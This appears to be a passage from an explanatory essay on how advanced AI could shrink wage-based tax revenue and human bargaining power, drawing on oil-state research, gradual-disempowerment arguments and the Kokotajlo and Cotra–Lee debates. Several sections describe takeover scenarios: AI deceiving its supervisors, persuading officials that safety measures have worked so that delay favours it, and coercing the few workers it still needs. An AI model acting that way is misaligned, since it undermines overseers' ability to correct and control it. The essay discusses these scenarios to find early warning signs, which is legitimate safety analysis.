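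The Anthropic scenario and the survey differ partly because the scenario describes work that AI does, while the survey's participants had to guess how soon employers would use what AI could do. Some of those guesses can be checked fairly soon. The economists expected people to use generative AI in 10% of US working hours by 2030, or 24% if progress was rapid, compared with just under 6% in mid-2025. If use passes 24% well before 2030 while growth stays near 2.5%, slow adoption will no longer explain the modest growth, and the case for weak links will be stronger.

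## Economic overtaking, human bargaining power and control over AI

The AI experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect labour's share of US income to fall to 40% by 2050 if AI surpasses people at most work by 2030. People could still be richer than today with such a small share. But taxes on wages also fund most governments, and the need for workers gives people some bargaining power with governments and employers. Separately, people could lose control of AI systems long before machines generate more income than people do.

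### Wages and the tax base

Most people live mainly on wages, and the governments of most rich countries indirectly depend on wages for most of their revenue. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine how taxation changes as machines become able to do virtually all economically valuable work. In their model, the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%.

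Suppose pay makes up half of national income and the government taxes it at 30%, raising 15% of national income. If pay falls to a fifth of national income, the same tax rate raises only 6%. Raising 15% again would take a 75% tax rate, and many people would then work less or stop. If national income has tripled in the meantime, 6% of it is worth more than 15% was before, but the government would probably have to support many more people without jobs.

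Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect governments to rely mainly on taxing consumption. Someone who lives on dividends escapes a tax on wages but pays a tax on spending. A tax on each token of AI output would fit this approach if only final customers paid it. A tax on the computers that run AI would discourage investment, so Korinek and Lockwood would keep it for a later stage.

That later stage comes if AI systems start to use most of what they produce, for instance to build more data centres. Nobody is then consuming anything that the government can tax. People would have to decide how much of the AI systems' capital to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In a simple version of this problem, the best yearly tax on the capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%. If the capital grows by 10% a year before tax, taking 4% leaves growth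 of about 6%. Taking 10% would bring in two and a half times as much at first, but the capital would stop growing, and after about 16 years the lower tax would bring in more each year.

The calculation assumes that people will still be able to make AI systems, or whoever controls them, pay the tax.

Labour's share of income is a useful warning here, although it is a poor measure of what machines produce. A fall in that share shrinks the part of national income that a wage tax can reach, whether AI or monopoly causes it. Governments can also watch where their revenue comes from. In 2022, taxes on corporate profits brought in less than 12% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

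These figures would probably give enough warning to change tax law, which takes a few years, but they might come too late for shared ownership. A sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of a whole country, will have to pay far more for shares in AI companies once everyone can see the gains coming. Korinek and Lockwood list such funds among the measures to take beforehand.

### Why governments and employers need people

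In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over their own societies without any AI system trying to seize power. The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. The reasoning they share has roughly four steps:

1. Governments and firms look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
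2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in nearly all of these roles.
3. Competition pushes governments and firms to use the substitute, including those that would prefer not to.
4. Governments and firms then gain less from people's cooperation, so they spend less on schools and health care and pay less attention to what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the control that people exercise openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, from the influence they have because institutions cannot run without them. They expect a loss in one area to cause losses in others, since people with less money also have less say in politics and culture.

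Workers have more bargaining power when production can't continue without them. At stage A of the translation office, the people who check pages could stop all output by striking. At stage C, where software can also check pages, a strike would reduce output by only 9.1%. Yet an hour of human work earns a quarter of a page at both stages. Pay can therefore stay the same while bargaining power falls sharply, so the removal test is a better guide to that power than wages or income shares.

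A whole workforce rarely walks out together, but the possibility limits what employers and governments dare to do. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders, which a ruler with obedient machines would not have to worry about.

### What happened in oil states

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives on income from oil or minerals instead of taxing its people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses rentier states as a comparison to argue that governments should tax AI now, while they still have a reason to look after citizens. It overstates the case by falsely claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

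Researchers disagree about whether resource wealth holds back democracy. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed those data and concluded that each side was partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic more than twice as often as those producing at least $100 worth per person a year, and five times as often as those producing at least $500 worth.

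Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, seven Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. The governments of those countries began to collect it only when they took over their oil industries in the 1970s.

If the same holds for AI, the danger depends on who collects the income from the machines. Private companies currently collect most of it, so governments still depend on taxing people's wages. A government that nationalised its AI industry, or taxed it heavily, would be more like the oil states after 1980. The taxes that could replace people's lost wages could therefore also make the government need its people less.

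Citizens may change their behaviour too. Ross describes a field experiment in an Indonesian district in which a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor public officials more, while a "windfall" treatment did not. People seem to watch a government more closely when they pay for it, so a population that lived on payments from AI profits might monitor its government less.

The evidence is much less clear for countries that were already democracies, partly because so few of them are rich in oil. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and others find that it can help bring down democracies in poorer countries. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Institutions can protect poorer countries too. Masi and colleagues found that in 62 developing countries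 between 1995 and 2015, income from concentrated resources tended to weaken a state's ability to raise taxes, but not where political institutions limited the power of the executive.

Some autocracies have also shared their oil wealth. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received a little over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when Equatorial Guinea's rate was still 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they have reason to fear a revolt. *The Intelligence Curse* replies that this incentive would weaken if a ruler had AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

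The record of oil states is therefore most worrying for people who already live under autocracies, and gives much less reason to expect an established democracy to collapse. But oil states still need people to govern and fight, and their oil will eventually run out. If AI can do nearly all work, neither limit applies, so even Norway's experience is only partly reassuring.

### Ownership, votes and redistribution

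*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages would end but finds the argument that humans would be economically disempowered unconvincing, because some people would still own capital and very capable AI could invest it for them. A commenter on the forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly expects AI-run companies to return most of their surplus to shareholders, and asks when this would amount to humanity losing power rather than a few people gaining it.

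That is a fair objection to the claim that all people would lose power, but it gives people who own almost nothing little reason to think they would keep theirs. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself predicts that only a small fraction of people will own the capital.

Owners can lose their position too. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gives the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. The example shows that owning the old source of wealth is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about people who own shares in the new one, provided that courts continue to enforce their rights.

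A second reply relies on politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses corporations run by AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and that governments could help those who lose their jobs. Governments could afford this if machines made the economy much larger. For example, if US output doubled from $33 trillion to $66 trillion a year while employees' pay halved from $16 trillion to $8 trillion, a tax of about 14% on the $58 trillion not paid to employees would replace all the lost pay.

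It is harder to say whether governments would choose to do this. Kulveit and colleagues expect votes to lose their effect as governments stop depending on voters, so continued elections would not answer their argument. But their argument also assumes that governments would let this happen over many years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass layoffs could instead produce a political reaction that slowed AI down or redistributed its profits while voters still had the power to do so.

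The outcome may depend on how many firms control the technology. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as an unlikely extreme.

No published statistic measures bargaining power directly. Strikes come closest to testing how much output would be lost without human workers, so one useful sign would be strikes in the same industry stopping less and less output. A rising share of government revenue from AI companies would show that the state was becoming less dependent on its people. If AI spreads gradually, both signs would probably appear years before elections lost their meaning, but they would help only if people responded while they still had influence.

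### The point of no return

The arguments about taxes and politics do not require AI systems to act against their owners' wishes. If some systems did, people could lose control while the economic statistics still looked normal. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued this in 2020 in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He focuses on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come well before any visible disaster, perhaps when a company deploys a system that later turns against it, and would probably be a period rather than a single day.

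Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from more capable AI, but they might require different abilities and take different amounts of time. Suppose AI able to transform the economy arrives in 2030 and takes five years to spread, so growth rises in 2035. Suppose also that AI able to take over a government arrives in 2032 and needs only a year to do so. The point of no return then comes in 2033, two years before growth changes.

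One reason to expect such a gap is that new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Kokotajlo imagines one that costs $1 million a day to run and becomes the power behind a political faction. A government or large company could afford the $365 million a year. Replacing a million workers with a million such systems would cost $365 trillion a year, more than three times the world's annual output.

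Kokotajlo thinks a system with harmful aims could win without conquering anything, by persuading officials that its safety measures had worked and that its critics were too anxious, because delay would then favor it. People could also cause the point of no return if a company or government that dismissed the risks used its AI to win the argument about them. In a cold war, countries might keep their best AI off the market, so it would barely affect growth.

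Regulation could also delay growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* considers the possibility that governments will keep AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine, in which case very strong AI could exist without making everybody rich.

Kokotajlo cites European conquest as a precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output was still following its old trend. The Industrial Revolution started in about 1760, and world growth really picked up only around 1850. Some conquests were also quick, such as Hernán Cortés's two-year conquest of Mexico.

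This shows that power can change hands before growth rises. But European expansion as a whole took about two centuries, and smallpox killed a large part of the population the conquerors faced in the Americas. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected growth to speed up first. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, which would be obvious. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano argued that companies will develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier products, so AI could speed up the economy in the months or years before substantially better versions appear. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind, and later wrote that the point of no return will probably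 come first.

Experience since 2020 supports Kokotajlo's view that economic growth lags behind progress in AI. AI can now do a great deal of skilled computer work, but productivity has grown at close to its long-run average. Some people had told him that anyone who saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 must see nearly the same chance of 8% world growth by 2025. The world economy grew at roughly its usual 3% in 2025. By their reasoning, this makes transformative AI by 2032 less likely, but if Kokotajlo is right, it is weak evidence either way.

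The other half of Christiano's argument, that AI could take control faster than it could transform an economy, has no comparable evidence. It depends on both what the most capable systems can do and how well people guard them. He could still be right if firms can adopt the next systems much more easily than they adopted earlier ones.

In Kokotajlo's scenarios, GDP, productivity and income shares would all change too late to serve as a warning. Tests of AI systems give results sooner, but tests of paid work measure the wrong abilities, since a system could fail at most freelance projects and still be good at deceiving its supervisors. Useful warning would have to come from tests of deception, persuasion and hacking, and from smaller failures that people noticed in time. Kokotajlo would judge how gradual a takeoff is partly by whether such failures come before larger ones, and partly by how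 many different systems and projects are close to the most advanced.

### AI that could survive without people

Cotra proposes a rival milestone, a self-sufficient AI population that could outlast humanity. This milestone does not depend on income or growth. Robots would have to keep power stations running, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips and build data centres to hold them. Writing in Planned Obsolescence in early 2026, Cotra thought that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

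The milestone matters for the risk of human extinction because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. It is less useful as a warning of AI takeover. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world while still relying on people for important physical work.

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks Cotra's forecast is far too early. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast was 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

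Part of Lee's case concerns tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have never written down. For example, thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular chipmaking machine from failing. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories without this knowledge. Cotra replies that AI companies will have a strong incentive to train systems on it, since chip production already limits their growth. Future systems might also work out what they lack by reading and experimenting. The argument about incentives is convincing for chip factories, but less so for the thousands of minor suppliers that nobody has much reason to automate.

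Lee's other main objection is that physical machines improve and spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. Humanoid robots are harder to build because they need hands that can pick things up without crushing them. They also have to work for years without expensive repairs, as a human body can.

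Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their minds than by their bodies, and that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If companies made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over 13. Ten million might be enough for Cotra, who speaks of millions of robot bodies. But if each robot wore out after a year, only about 5 million would be working in the tenth year, and many of those would be needed to build replacements.

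Lee also expects specialised machines with human helpers to remain cheaper than humanoid robots for most tasks. Machines might do 99% of a job while a person loads the parts and makes repairs. Those tasks are spread around the world, so someone has to be at a mine in Chile when the machine there breaks. Suppose AI production relies on 30 million jobs and machines take over 99% of the work. The remaining work would fill only 300,000 jobs, but it would still require a million people if it were spread over a million sites too far apart to share workers.

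Cotra wants to track how many people AI production depends on. Cotra guesses that the number is now in the tens of millions, and researchers could map every step from mines to data centres to track it as it falls. At a million, people could still stop the machines by refusing to work. Once it reached thousands or hundreds, AI systems might need to coerce or recruit only a small group.

This count would probably give years of warning if robots take over gradually, but nobody publishes it yet. Lee would instead watch the cost, reliability and number of humanoid robots. Robot sales would give no warning of the second route Cotra describes, in which extremely capable AI directs people and robots in laboratory research and designs microscopic machines that copy themselves.
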